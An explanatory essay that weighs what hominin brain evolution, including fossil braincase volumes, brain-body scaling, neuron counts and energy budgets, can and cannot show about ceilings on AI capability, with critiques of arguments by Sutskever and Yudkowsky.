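# What hominin brain evolution can and cannot tell us about the limits of AI capability

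## Brains, fossils and what a capability ceiling would be

Hominins are the living and extinct members of the human lineage since it split from that of chimpanzees. Their brains grew roughly fourfold over some seven million years, and one species, *Homo sapiens*, came to dominate the planet. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often reason from this history about how far machine ability could rise above human ability, and whether whatever limited brains would also limit machines.

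Writers disagree about whether human brains are close to the limits of what physics allows. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that brains fall well short of those limits and that machines could get near them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said on Google DeepMind's podcast that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* explores the contrary premise: if brains already work about as efficiently as physics allows, then AI will have to resemble a brain and will need brain-like amounts of computing power and data. Another dispute is over what the gap between chimpanzees and humans implies, since it opened quickly in evolutionary terms and had enormous effects. Yudkowsky takes it as a hint that AI could make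 a similar leap. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answers that natural selection may have begun to favour the relevant abilities only late, in which case the leap reflects a change in what evolution was selecting for. These writers have much the same facts about skulls, apes and energy budgets, so they mostly disagree about what those facts show about machines.

### The hominin family tree

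d’Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues (2026), in *Parting ways*, pooled genome-based estimates of when the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. They arrived at about 8.0 million years ago, with a range of 7.3 to 8.7 million, which is older than the four to six million years that textbooks long gave. The oldest plausible hominin, *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* from Chad, lived a little over seven million years ago.

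The australopiths, African hominins that walked upright and had brains not much larger than a chimpanzee's, appeared about 4.2 million years ago. Their name covers a loose group of species rather than a single branch. *Clades, Grades, and the Genus Problem* points out that some species of *Australopithecus* are more closely related to later humans than to other *Australopithecus*. Most researchers suppose that the genus *Homo* arose among the australopiths. *Homo erectus* existed by about two million years ago and survived in Java until roughly 110,000 years ago.

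Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* appeared late in hominin evolution. Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues (2026) review genetic evidence in *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* that puts their last common ancestor between 765,000 and 550,000 years ago. The same team dates the presence of *Homo sapiens* in Africa to more than 300,000 years ago. Neanderthals died out around 40,000 years ago.

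For most of this time several hominin species lived at once, and brain size did not increase in all of them. *Homo naledi*, known from bones left in a South African cave between about 335,000 and 241,000 years ago, had a brain about the size of a gorilla's. *Homo floresiensis*, on the Indonesian island of Flores, had an even smaller brain and lived more recently.

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives braincase volumes of 300 to 370 ml for the earliest hominins, 405 ml for the average chimpanzee and 1,330 ml for the average living human. The average human braincase is therefore a little over three times the size of a chimpanzee's and nearly four times that of the earliest hominins. Chimpanzees can only roughly represent the starting point, because their lineage has also had eight million years to change since it split from ours. Individuals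 also vary a good deal around these averages. *The Taung child and the biogeographic and palaeoclimatic drivers* gives a chimpanzee range of 307 to 461 ml. Tattersall and colleagues also list 29 *Homo sapiens* skulls from the late Ice Age with a mean of 1,499 ml, about an eighth larger than today's average.

### Measuring a brain that has rotted away

Brains do not fossilize, but the inside of the skull sometimes survives, and a cast of it, called an endocast, reproduces the outer form of the brain. Researchers used to line the braincase with latex, make a plaster cast from the mould and measure how much water the cast displaced. Most now scan the skull with X-rays (computed tomography, or CT) and use software to fill the cavity. The two methods usually agree, but Tattersall and colleagues cite a skull from Ngawi in Java that measured 870 ml by water displacement and 959 ml by CT. They suspect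 that damage to a specimen affects the result more than the choice of method does.

Fossil skulls are usually damaged. In *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi*, Cofran, Hurst and Hawks (2026) had to mirror the surviving parts of the most complete *Homo naledi* skull from one side to the other, then estimate what was still missing. They did this fifteen times, taking the missing shape from thirteen fossils, the fossil average and the modern human average. The fifteen results differed less than almost any two modern human endocasts do, so the choice of source made little difference.

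An endocast is slightly larger than the brain it represents, because membranes, blood vessels and fluid also fill the skull. In primates, endocast volume in millilitres almost equals brain mass in grams, and writers in this field use the two interchangeably.

Fossils are a fairly secure guide to brain size, but a less secure one to internal structure. In *What do brain endocasts tell us?*, Labra, Mounier and colleagues (2023) scanned a living woman's head to make an endocast, and scanned her brain in the same session. They then asked fourteen experts to mark the brain's grooves using only the endocast. The experts saw the grooves reasonably well but often misnamed them, and with an extinct species there is no brain to check the names against.

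### Why volume is only a proxy for ability

Brain size is only loosely related to ability across living animals. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024) lists brains of up to 9,200 g in sperm whales and 6,000 g in elephants, far heavier than a human brain. Gorillas and oxen both have brains of about 500 g but lead very different lives. Crows and their relatives show sophisticated behaviour with brains of 6 to 15 g. This is partly because equal volumes of brain can have very different contents. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that 97 percent of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that coordinates its steps.

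Researchers can correct for body size, since a large body may need a large brain to run it. An increase in brain size relative to body size is called encephalization. But the correction requires a body weight, and fossil skulls are seldom found with enough of the skeleton to estimate one. Even for the *Homo naledi* individual with the well-preserved skull and surviving hip and shoulder joints, Cofran and colleagues could only narrow the weight to between 37 and 51 kg.

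Some hominins do not fit a simple link between brain size and ability. Australopiths had begun to make stone tools by about 2.6 million years ago, which is beyond anything wild apes do, yet Tattersall and colleagues find no increase in australopith brain size at that time or afterward. *Homo naledi* had a gorilla-sized brain, but the folds in its frontal lobe resemble a modern human's in a region active in speech and toolmaking. Cofran and colleagues think that the species may have carried its dead deep into a dark cave, which would have taken planning. Other researchers dispute parts of that interpretation, and the shape of the frontal lobe might simply reflect how the brain sat above the eye sockets. Still, someone who ranked hominins by brain volume alone would have put *Homo naledi* beside the australopiths and would not have expected humanlike folds or planned treatment of the dead.

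### Three kinds of ceiling

A claim that ability has a ceiling can mean at least three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A biological ceiling is the highest ability that natural selection could produce in brains, given the resources living bodies need and the strain they can bear. The anthropologists Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik proposed an example called the gray ceiling. They estimated that an ape mother who feeds her young alone cannot supply enough calories for a species with brains above about 700 g. All known *Homo naledi* brains fall below that limit, as chimpanzee brains do. Human brains weigh nearly twice the limit, and they argue that humans exceeded it because other adults helped to feed the children. So a biological ceiling can move when a species changes its way of life, without any change in the laws of physics.

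A task ceiling is the best performance a task allows, either because the task can be solved completely or because the rest depends on chance. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, and an attentive ten-year-old can play as well as any player can. No brain or computer, however large, can predict the toss of a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run.

An engineering ceiling is the highest ability that built machines could reach with the available energy, materials and methods. The usual illustration is speed. According to the companion text to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, while transistors switch billions of times a second. Even if the work of one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in sequence, a billion switches a second would do the work of a million spikes, ten thousand times the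 neuron's rate. This comparison of single components shows that hardware isn't bound by the speed limit of neurons. It doesn't show that anyone knows how to make the hardware think, or that faster thought would be better.

The three ceilings can be at different levels. The calories a mother can find don't limit a data centre, which draws its power from a grid. Faster transistors don't make coin tosses easier to predict. The engineering ceiling is not necessarily the highest, because it depends on current methods. In 1950, no engineer could build a machine that recognised faces, although infants did it easily. Some constraints apply to both brains and machines, since in both, signals take time to travel and computation gives off heat. But a shared constraint can severely limit one system while leaving another with plenty of room to improve, so anyone who applies a limit on brains to machines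 has to show that it constrains both at about the same point.

### Height and speed

The height of a ceiling is a separate question from how quickly something approaches it. AI forecasters use "takeoff" to mean both the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it and the speed of that change. A takeoff could be abrupt but stop at a low ceiling, or be slow and continue for centuries.

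A standard growth curve makes the independence plain. Let $A$ be ability, $C$ the ceiling and $r$ the rate of growth when nothing yet stands in the way:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = rA\left(1 - \frac{A}{C}\right)$$

When $A$ is one percent of $C$, the bracket equals 0.99, and growth runs at 99 percent of its unhindered pace. If the ceiling were a thousand times higher, the bracket would equal 0.99999, a difference that no fossil series or benchmark could detect. We can therefore estimate $r$ from early growth but learn almost nothing about $C$. The height of the ceiling shows in the data only when the curve begins to bend, and even then an observer must rule out other causes of the bend. Real abilities need not follow this curve, but the same problem arises with many other curves that start steeply and level off late.

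Most evolutionary arguments bear on only one of the two quantities, speed or the height of the ceiling. The short time between the common ancestor with chimpanzees and modern humans is evidence about speed, if it is evidence about AI at all. The width of the human birth canal bears only on the height of the biological ceiling.

### The four links from skulls to machines

An argument from hominin brains to a conclusion about AI requires four inferences: from a change in brains to a change in cognitive ability, from cognitive ability to reproductive success, from brains to machines, and from the observed range to an unobserved one.

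**From brain change to cognitive ability.** Brain volume and intelligence are weakly correlated among living people. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* cites correlations of 0.19 and 0.24 from two large analyses. Squaring these figures shows that about 4 to 6 percent of the variation in intelligence is associated with brain volume. The same relationship may not hold for differences between species, because millions of years of selection can reorganise a brain as well as enlarge it. A large gain in hominin ability may therefore owe little to volume, and the weak correlation among living people does not show that volume mattered little in evolution.

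**From ability to reproductive success.** Natural selection favours intelligence only so far as it leads to more surviving offspring, so its benefits must outweigh the energy the brain uses. According to Mahon, the brain takes around 20 percent of an adult's resting energy and more than 65 percent of a child's at the age of four or five. A brain may stop growing because more tissue would add no ability, or because the added ability would not make up for the extra food needed. The skulls look the same in either case, but only the first would suggest a limit on intelligence itself. Tattersall and colleagues offer a version of the second explanation for the shrinkage of human brains since the Ice Age. They suggest that once people thought in symbols and language, a smaller brain was enough and the surplus became a burden. This is conjecture, but it illustrates how brain size and reproductive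 success could diverge. Mahon also mentions the idea that large brains began as a by-product of richer food for mothers, in which case greater ability was not what first drove their growth.

An argument from brain evolution to AI needs a common measure, and it is not obvious what in a machine corresponds to a millilitre of brain. Candidates include the number of adjustable connections in an artificial neural network and the computing power used to train it. Mahon finds that the types of neurons, their electrical behaviour and the circuits they form are strikingly similar across marsupial and placental mammals. Comparing a large mammal brain with a small one therefore holds much of the design constant, while comparing a brain with a chip holds almost nothing constant. Brains and machines also have different origins, since engineers can aim directly at an ability and can discard a design that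 evolution would have had to modify step by step.

Known average brain volumes for hominins range from about 300 ml to about 1,500 ml, a factor of five. Forecasts about AI routinely concern increases in computing power by a factor of a thousand or more. A trend that holds across a factor of five may continue, flatten or reverse across a factor of a thousand. Researchers also disagree about how brain size increased within the observed range. Tattersall and colleagues think the increases came mostly with new species, while Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, find that they happened within species.

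If someone gives each of the four links an 80 percent chance of holding, and the chances are independent, the whole argument has a $0.8^4$, or about 41 percent, chance of holding. Some arguments depend little on one link or another. For example, the claim that machines are free of the birth canal's limit on brain size needs no theory of why brains grew, but it does need a reason to think that more hardware would bring more ability.

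## The graph of brain mass against body mass

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, showed a graph of brain mass against body mass at NeurIPS, a yearly machine learning conference, and drew a hopeful lesson from it. Dastin (2024), in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, reported for Reuters that Sutskever was accepting a "Test of Time" award for a paper he had written a decade earlier with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Much of his talk concerned pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a vast store of existing text. Sutskever argued that this method was nearing its end for lack of new data, and he discussed what researchers might try instead.

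The graph plotted each animal's body mass on the horizontal axis and its brain mass on the vertical. Mammals lay along one straight line, with non-human primates close to it, while hominins had a separate, steeper line. Sutskever found the graph through a Google search and liked it as a rare example of a neat result in biology. He took the steeper line as a precedent for AI, since it showed that evolution had once found a different way to scale. He thought AI developers had so far scaled only the first thing they had learned to scale.

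He didn't say what the second thing would be, how far it would take AI or how fast, and he didn't explain the steeper line. He had offered an explanation at the same conference in 2017, with a similar slide. Once the main danger to early humans was other humans, he suggested then, a slightly cleverer individual could always gain by outwitting the rest, so each gain in intelligence would create pressure for more. He joked that at least one scientific paper supported the idea. He used it to argue for self-play, in which AI systems improve by competing with one another. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said the missing piece was in how models learn: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people."

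### Why the mammals form a line

For about a century biologists have described the relation between brain and body with a power law. If $B$ is brain mass and $M$ is body mass, then

$$B = kM^a$$

where $k$ and $a$ are constants that researchers estimate from data. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log B = \log k + a\log M$$

which is the equation of a straight line. The exponent $a$ is its slope, and $k$ sets its height. An exponent of 1 would mean that brains keep pace with bodies. The exponent for mammals is lower, so large mammals have small brains for their size: by Mahon's figures, the brain makes up about 2 percent of a human's weight and as much as 10 percent of a shrew's. The anthropology magazine SAPIENS gives an example with an exponent of two-thirds. A dachshund weighs about 27 times as much as a squirrel, so its brain should weigh $27^{2/3}$, or nine times, as much, and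 it does.

Logarithmic axes also make the relation look tighter than it is. Mammal brains range from less than 0.1 g to more than 9 kg, so the vertical axis covers about five orders of magnitude. An animal whose brain is twice as heavy as the line predicts sits only 0.3 orders of magnitude above it, which is easy to overlook.

### The encephalization quotient

Eugène Dubois, the Dutch anatomist who dug up the first *Homo erectus* on Java in the 1890s, thought that an animal's distance from the line would reveal its intelligence. He calculated that his fossil scored about twice as high as the apes and half as high as living humans. The modern form of his measure is the encephalization quotient (EQ), which divides an animal's actual brain mass by the mass that the line predicts:

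$$EQ = \frac{B}{kM^a}$$

The psychologist Harry Jerison's widely used line for mammals has $a = 2/3$ and $k = 0.12$, with both masses in grams. For a human of 65 kg the expected brain is

$$0.12 \times 65{,}000^{2/3} \approx 194\text{ g}$$

and a brain of 1,350 g therefore has an EQ of $1350/194$, or about 7.

The human encephalization quotient (EQ) depends heavily on the choice of line. Mahon reports exponents between roughly 0.55 and 0.8 in different studies. If each line passes through the same reference animal, a 3.25 kg cat with a 26 g brain, a 65 kg human has an EQ of almost 10 with the lowest exponent and less than 5 with the highest. The EQ also depends on the comparison group. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives humans an EQ of seven against other mammals but only three against other primates.

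EQ is a poor measure of ability. Capuchin monkeys score between 2.4 and 4.8, and chimpanzees and gorillas between 1.5 and 3, yet the apes are more flexible thinkers. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, note that the African elephant's EQ of 1.3 puts it alongside the walrus, the camel and the squirrel, which doesn't fit how elephants behave. EQ also changes with body mass even when the brain stays the same. If the human in the example gained 15 kg, their EQ would drop from 7 to 6.

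### Are hominins on a line of their own?

Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019), in *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, tested how unusual hominin brains are among primates. They estimated the relation between body mass and braincase volume from more than 200 living primate species, allowing for the resemblance between close relatives. They left every hominin out of the estimate and then predicted each hominin's braincase volume from its body mass and its place in the family tree. For *Homo sapiens* they predicted 438 ml, but the actual figure in their data is 1,478 ml, which is 238 percent larger. Neanderthal braincases were 201 percent larger than predicted, and even those of *Paranthropus boisei*, the hominin closest to expectation, were 51 percent larger.

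The human figure comes from 66 fossil skulls, but the average for living people, though smaller, would still be three times the prediction. Miller and colleagues explain why an earlier analysis put the human excess at only 10 percent. That analysis ignored shared ancestry, and it included humans when fitting the line. Because humans are the most extreme point, including them shifted the line towards them.

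Hominins do stand far above the primate line. Whether they have a different slope is harder to establish, because the hominin and mammal slopes are fitted to different kinds of data. The mammal line compares living species from shrews to whales. The nine hominins in the data of Miller and colleagues are close relatives that lived at different times over more than three million years, and the average female weighed between 30 and 65 kg in all of them. A plain straight-line fit to those nine points has a slope of about 1.3, twice the usual mammal value. Yet *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens* have braincases of 969 and 1,478 ml in this data set, and no exponent of body mass can explain that difference, because female body mass is 57 kg in both.

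What happened is that $k$ changed while bodies were also growing. Between an earlier and a later species, the slope that appears on the graph is

$$\text{apparent slope} = a + \frac{\Delta \log k}{\Delta \log M}$$

where $\Delta$ means the change from one species to the other. *Australopithecus afarensis*, which lived more than three million years ago, had a body mass of 30 kg and a braincase of 458 ml. Joining it to *Homo sapiens* gives an apparent slope of 1.8. But the primate relation, applied to the two body masses, has a slope of only 0.65. Larger bodies account for a factor of 1.5 in brain size, and the remaining factor of 2.1 is a rise in brain size at a given body mass. Had hominin bodies stayed the same size while their brains grew just as much relative to expectation, the line would have been vertical, and nobody would have read a scaling exponent from it.

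The pattern can also depend on which species are included. For the body weights estimated for *Homo naledi*, one of the omitted species, the line through the nine hominins would predict a braincase of about 625 to 960 ml, but Mahon gives the actual range as 465 to 610 ml. The palaeoanthropologist John Hawks, in *Brain-body allometry revisited across mammals*, doubts that any simple pattern will hold across all hominins, because brains and bodies changed in different ways on different branches. He suspects that a few well-known members of *Homo* create the appearance of one.

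Miller and colleagues found some support for a real shift. They compared a model in which species drift at random around one brain-body relation with one in which the height and slope of that relation can change at particular points in the tree. The second model placed shifts towards larger brains along the human lineage, but it performed better on only one of the two hominin family trees they tried. The drift model performed clearly better on the other. Both analyses show that hominin brains grew larger relative to bodies, but they differ on whether explaining this requires a change in the brain-body relation.

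### The mammal line is a curve

The other half of Sutskever's contrast, the single straight line for mammals, has fared worse. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, examined 1,504 mammal species and found that the relation bends even on logarithmic axes. They added a squared term to the equation:

$$\log B = \log k + b\log M + c(\log M)^2$$

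Their estimate of $c$ is −0.019, so every tenfold increase in body mass lowers the slope by about 0.04. The slope falls by roughly 44 percent from the smallest mammals to the largest.

Venditti and colleagues found that a single curve fits the data much better than a separate straight line for each order of mammals, such as rodents or carnivores. Biologists had long reported that each order has its own slope, and had proposed various biological reasons. Orders of small animals have steep slopes because they occupy the steep part of the curve. Once the researchers allowed for this, the curve did not differ significantly between orders. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) extended the result to 4,679 species, including birds, fish and insects. It tested 51 subgroups for a curve of their own and found five that deviated,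 none of them primates. For a sperm whale, a straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kg and the curve predicts about 7 kg, while the actual brain weighs about 7.8 kg.

Baker and colleagues also found that the slope depends on what is compared. It averaged 0.59 across species, in a sample of 376 vertebrates, and 0.41 among individuals of the same species. Brains therefore have no single scaling exponent, and the slope along one lineage through time is a third quantity.

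The curve flattens as bodies get larger, which makes a steep rise in brain mass among large-bodied primates such as hominins more surprising. Venditti and colleagues found that relative brain mass changed at 23 times the background rate for mammals on the branch leading to humans. A lineage can therefore move far from the common relation quickly. This is good evidence for a weak form of Sutskever's precedent, in which a lineage changes its height above a shared curve. There is much less evidence for a new exponent.

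Such departures are also less rare than the slide suggested. Every order of mammals has some branches with raised rates of change. The rate for Temminck's mouse, an African rodent, is almost 21 times the background rate, close to the human figure, and the rate for the branch leading to living elephants is 16 times the background rate. These rates count shrinkage as well as growth, so the mouse's high rate doesn't mean that it was evolving a large brain. Still, many lineages have departed from the usual relation between brain and body mass without anything like the human outcome.

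### What the extra brain consists of

Mass and volume don't measure how many cells a brain contains. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to count them. Researchers dissolve the tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stain those that belong to neurons and count a sample. Her team's count for humans is 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception and thought. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* cites an estimate of 28 billion neurons in the whole chimpanzee brain, and Herculano-Houzel gives six to seven billion for the chimpanzee cortex.

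| | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1,500 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| African elephant | about 4,600 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The elephant's extra neurons are in its cerebellum. Its cerebral cortex weighs more than twice as much as a human's but has only a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found about 3,700 neurons per milligram in the elephant's cortical grey matter, compared with about 21,000 in a human's.

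These counts rest on very few brains. The elephant figures come from one adult male. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that the well-known human figure of 86 billion neurons is an average from four men, whose counts ranged from 79 to 95 billion. With so few brains, the true average could be anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second laboratory used the same method on five elderly women and found between 62 and 72 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. But even the lowest human count is more than twice the chimpanzee estimate, so if that estimate is roughly right, humans still have many more neurons than chimpanzees.

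Herculano-Houzel's *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009) describes the human brain as a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". In rodents, larger brains have larger, more widely spaced neurons, so brain mass grows faster than the number of neurons. In primates, including humans, the two grow roughly in proportion. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014), from the same line of research, reports that the human brain has the mass expected for its number of neurons and the expected volumes of grey and white matter. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016), by Herculano-Houzel's team, reports that the prefrontal region, at the front of the cortex, also has no more than its expected share of neurons. Miller and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different method. They found that the human neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, is very large for human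 body size but not for human brain size.

The human brain is "238 percent larger than expected" for a primate of human weight, but it is also a "scaled-up primate brain", built much as a primate brain of its size should be. Sutskever's graph plots only brain mass against body mass, where humans are exceptional. Someone who started from neuron counts could argue for the opposite lesson about AI, that evolution found no new way to scale and made more of an existing design.

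### Brains are not on the ability axis

Neither axis measures intelligence. Brain mass is tissue that an animal has to grow and supply with energy, and body mass roughly predicts how much of it the animal has. A lineage that rises above the trend line has evolved more brain than is usual for its body size. The graph doesn't show whether each extra gram adds more ability than the last, or less.

Unlike this graph, the scaling laws of machine learning relate computing power, data and model size to performance, usually measured as a model's error in predicting text. A change in the slope of a scaling law would mean that developers were getting a different return from their computing power. The hominin line is more like a record of a company spending a growing share of its budget on computers. That spending may well make the company's models better, but the budget alone isn't enough to work out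 how much better. The graph therefore can't be used to estimate the marginal return on computing power, the height of any ceiling on AI capability, or the speed of approach to one.

Artificial networks are made of units also called neurons, so neuron counts might seem a better basis than brain mass for comparing them with brains. Sutskever used that likeness elsewhere in the same talk to argue that an artificial network ten layers deep should be able to do whatever a person can do in a tenth of a second. A critic in *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* objects that this assumes an artificial neuron does the same computing work as a living one.

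Even among animals, researchers disagree about how well neuron counts predict ability. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues argue that the number of neurons in the cortex best explains why humans outthink elephants. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) finds the evidence ambiguous even for primates, the group whose thinking researchers have studied most. If more neurons reliably meant better thinking, the effect should also appear within a species. Guppies bred for larger brains show it, but laboratory mice don't. In humans the evidence is indirect and moderate, and it differs between the sexes.

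## The claim that brain growth shows no diminishing returns

Neither brain mass nor neuron count measures ability, so nobody can tell from a skull how much benefit extra brain tissue brought. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to infer the benefit from the tissue's energy use. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and natural selection tends to remove such tissue unless it brings enough benefit to make up for the energy it uses. If hominin brains kept growing over millions of years, he argued, the additional tissue must have kept bringing enough benefit.

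Yudkowsky's interest in the question came from the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer machine, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Whether this could happen depends on how much a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear pile, where a splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer than one.

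One argument for the second outcome is that many computing problems require multiplying the hardware for each further gain of the same size in performance. A machine that needed ten times as much hardware for every further step would soon be unable to get enough. Yudkowsky takes hominin evolution as evidence against this argument.

### The argument from the energy budget

A marginal return is the extra benefit from one more unit of something. An investor with several projects does best by moving money to whichever has the highest marginal return until the returns are about equal. Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to the body, where energy can go to the brain, the immune system or any other organ, and the return is surviving offspring. If a little more energy would do far more good in the immune system than in the brain, individuals with slightly smaller brains and stronger immune systems would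 leave more descendants. A species should therefore settle near the point where an extra unit of energy gives roughly the same return in any organ.

Suppose a mutation lets the human brain do its present work on 19 percent of the body's energy instead of the usual 20. The species could keep its present ability and save the energy, or it could evolve greater ability that uses all of the saved energy and more. Similarly, a household that switches to efficient bulbs will spend less on lighting if it already has as much light as it wants, but if it wants more, it may add so many lamps that its bill goes up. Economists call this second outcome the Jevons paradox.

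Yudkowsky assumes that the algorithms in hominin brains, meaning the ways neural circuits process information, improved over time. Yet brains grew and used more energy instead of shrinking. He concludes that extra brain still added significant ability, and that extra ability still added a significant number of offspring. He thinks this favours AI forecasts in which a machine makes large gains on existing computers.

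Yudkowsky concedes that fourfold growth tells us "very little quantitatively" about what larger brains would bring if the algorithms stayed the same. It does refute the idea that reaching human intelligence took a hundredfold increase in brain size. But it can't separate the return in ability from a larger brain from the return in offspring from greater ability. The second return can be poor. John von Neumann, for example, was one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century and had only one child. Yudkowsky also mentions difficult births as a possible reason why brains stopped growing, though he doubts that humans are right up against that limit. In a footnote he allows that one of the two returns may have levelled off in recent evolution.

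### What fourfold growth allows

A small model shows how weak a constraint the growth is. Let $F$ be fitness and $B$ brain size:

$$F = AB^{\alpha} - cB$$

Here $A$ sets how much a brain of a given size is worth, $c$ is the cost of each unit of brain, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly returns diminish. If $\alpha$ is 1, doubling the brain doubles the benefit. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, doubling the brain adds only 41 percent. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, fitness is highest at

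$$B^* = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{c}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha = 0.5$, $A = 20$ and $c = 1$, the best brain size is 100 units. If $A$ then doubles to 40, perhaps because the environment has become more demanding, one more unit of brain at that size adds a benefit of 2 and takes away only 1, so individuals with larger brains do better. The added benefit falls as brains grow, reaching 1 at 400 units, which is the new best size. Halving $c$ instead would also make the best brain four times larger. Brains can therefore quadruple even though returns diminish strongly throughout.

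| $\alpha$ | Extra benefit from doubling the brain | Rise in $A/c$ needed for a brain four times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 percent | 3.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 41 percent | 2-fold |
| 0.9 | 87 percent | 1.15-fold |

Knowing that brains grew fourfold isn't enough to tell which row describes hominins. We would also need to know how $A$ and $c$ changed, and skulls don't record either. If $\alpha$ were 1 or more, the model would have no finite best size, so brains that settle at some size are a sign that returns diminish relative to costs. Yudkowsky's own balancing argument also requires this, so he can only claim that returns didn't diminish sharply.

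His thought experiment, however, concerns a particular cause of growth, and the model gives his argument more support in that case. Suppose better algorithms let each unit of brain do the work of $e$ units. The benefit becomes $A(eB)^{\alpha}$, and the best brain size rises in proportion to $e^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a fourfold gain in efficiency makes the best brain four times larger. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the same growth would take a gain of about 260,000-fold, which is hard to believe.

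If returns were logarithmic, so that each equal gain required multiplying brain size by the same factor, the benefit would be $A\ln(eB)$. The best size would then be $A/c$, which does not depend on $e$, so better algorithms would not have enlarged the brain. If returns flattened faster than that, better algorithms would have shrunk it. So if improved algorithms alone drove the growth of hominin brains, the growth does rule out the kind of returns that Yudkowsky most wanted to exclude.

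But even with logarithmic returns, brains would quadruple if $A$ quadrupled or $c$ fell to a quarter. Richer food lowers the effective cost of brain tissue, and cleverer rivals raise its value. Hominins probably experienced both. The argument is only as strong as the evidence that efficiency, rather than food or circumstances, caused most of the growth, and fossils provide little evidence on that question.

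### Growth with long pauses

In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) merged fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls from the last 3.2 million years. Where the studies gave different volumes or ages for a skull, he took the median. He excluded the large-toothed australopiths, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* because he considered them separate from the broad lineage that led to modern humans. He then grouped the skulls into bins of 100,000 years, roughly the precision of their dates, and tested whether brain size in each stretch of the series changed more or less steadily than a random walk.

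Brain size barely changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, then increased until 1.5 million years ago. Growth paused again until about 700,000 years ago and then resumed until the end of the Ice Age. Brains were growing for only about 1.2 million of the 3.2 million years. The boundaries between these phases are blurred, and the result partly depends on the width of the time bins. Gingerich could no longer distinguish the growth phases from random change with bins of 50,000 years, or the pauses from random change with bins of 200,000 years. The turning points stayed near the same dates in most versions of the analysis. He found no simple explanation for them in the records of climate, animal life or hominin behaviour.

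By 800,000 years ago, hominin brains had not grown for 700,000 years, but growth later resumed, so the plateau was not a limit on brain size. In the model, brain size stops changing whenever $A$ and $c$ stop changing, whatever the value of $\alpha$, so a plateau alone is weak evidence about whether more brain could bring more ability.

The series also bears on Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that algorithms improved. He argued that natural selection can change organ size quickly, so if a human were only an enlarged australopith, the enlargement would have taken much less time. Gingerich estimates that average brain size typically moved up or down by 0.15 standard deviations in a generation. If every generation had moved upwards at that rate, the whole increase since 3.2 million years ago, about 13 standard deviations, would have taken fewer than 90 generations, or a little over two thousand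 years. The short-term rate is an extrapolation from fossils, and a real population might not sustain it. Still, the long-term trend was more than a thousand times slower. Hominins were evidently not held back by a shortage of larger brains for selection to act on. The delay could reflect slow improvement in algorithms, as Yudkowsky thinks, but it would be explained equally well if larger brains had serious drawbacks or brought too little benefit.

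Yudkowsky judged that a graph of brain size against time was straight or curved slightly upwards, with no sign of slowing. The shape depends on whether the graph shows absolute or proportional growth. The averages that Tattersall and colleagues give are 446 ml for *Australopithecus afarensis*, 825 ml for *Homo ergaster*, an early African species often counted as *Homo erectus*, and 1,499 ml for late Ice Age *Homo sapiens*. The first step added 379 ml and the second 674 ml, which looks like acceleration, but each step multiplied brain size by about 1.8, so proportional growth was steady. Testing for diminishing returns would require plotting ability, instead of brain size, on the vertical axis.

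### Did brains grow within species or between them?

The balancing argument applies within a population, where individuals with slightly larger brains leave more offspring. But *Through Time and Across Traits* describes an alternative, proposed by the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Niles Eldredge, in which individual hominin species hardly changed and average brain size rose because larger-brained species outlasted smaller-brained ones. The trend would then reflect which species survived, possibly for reasons unrelated to their brains, and would not show how much an extra gram of brain benefited an individual.

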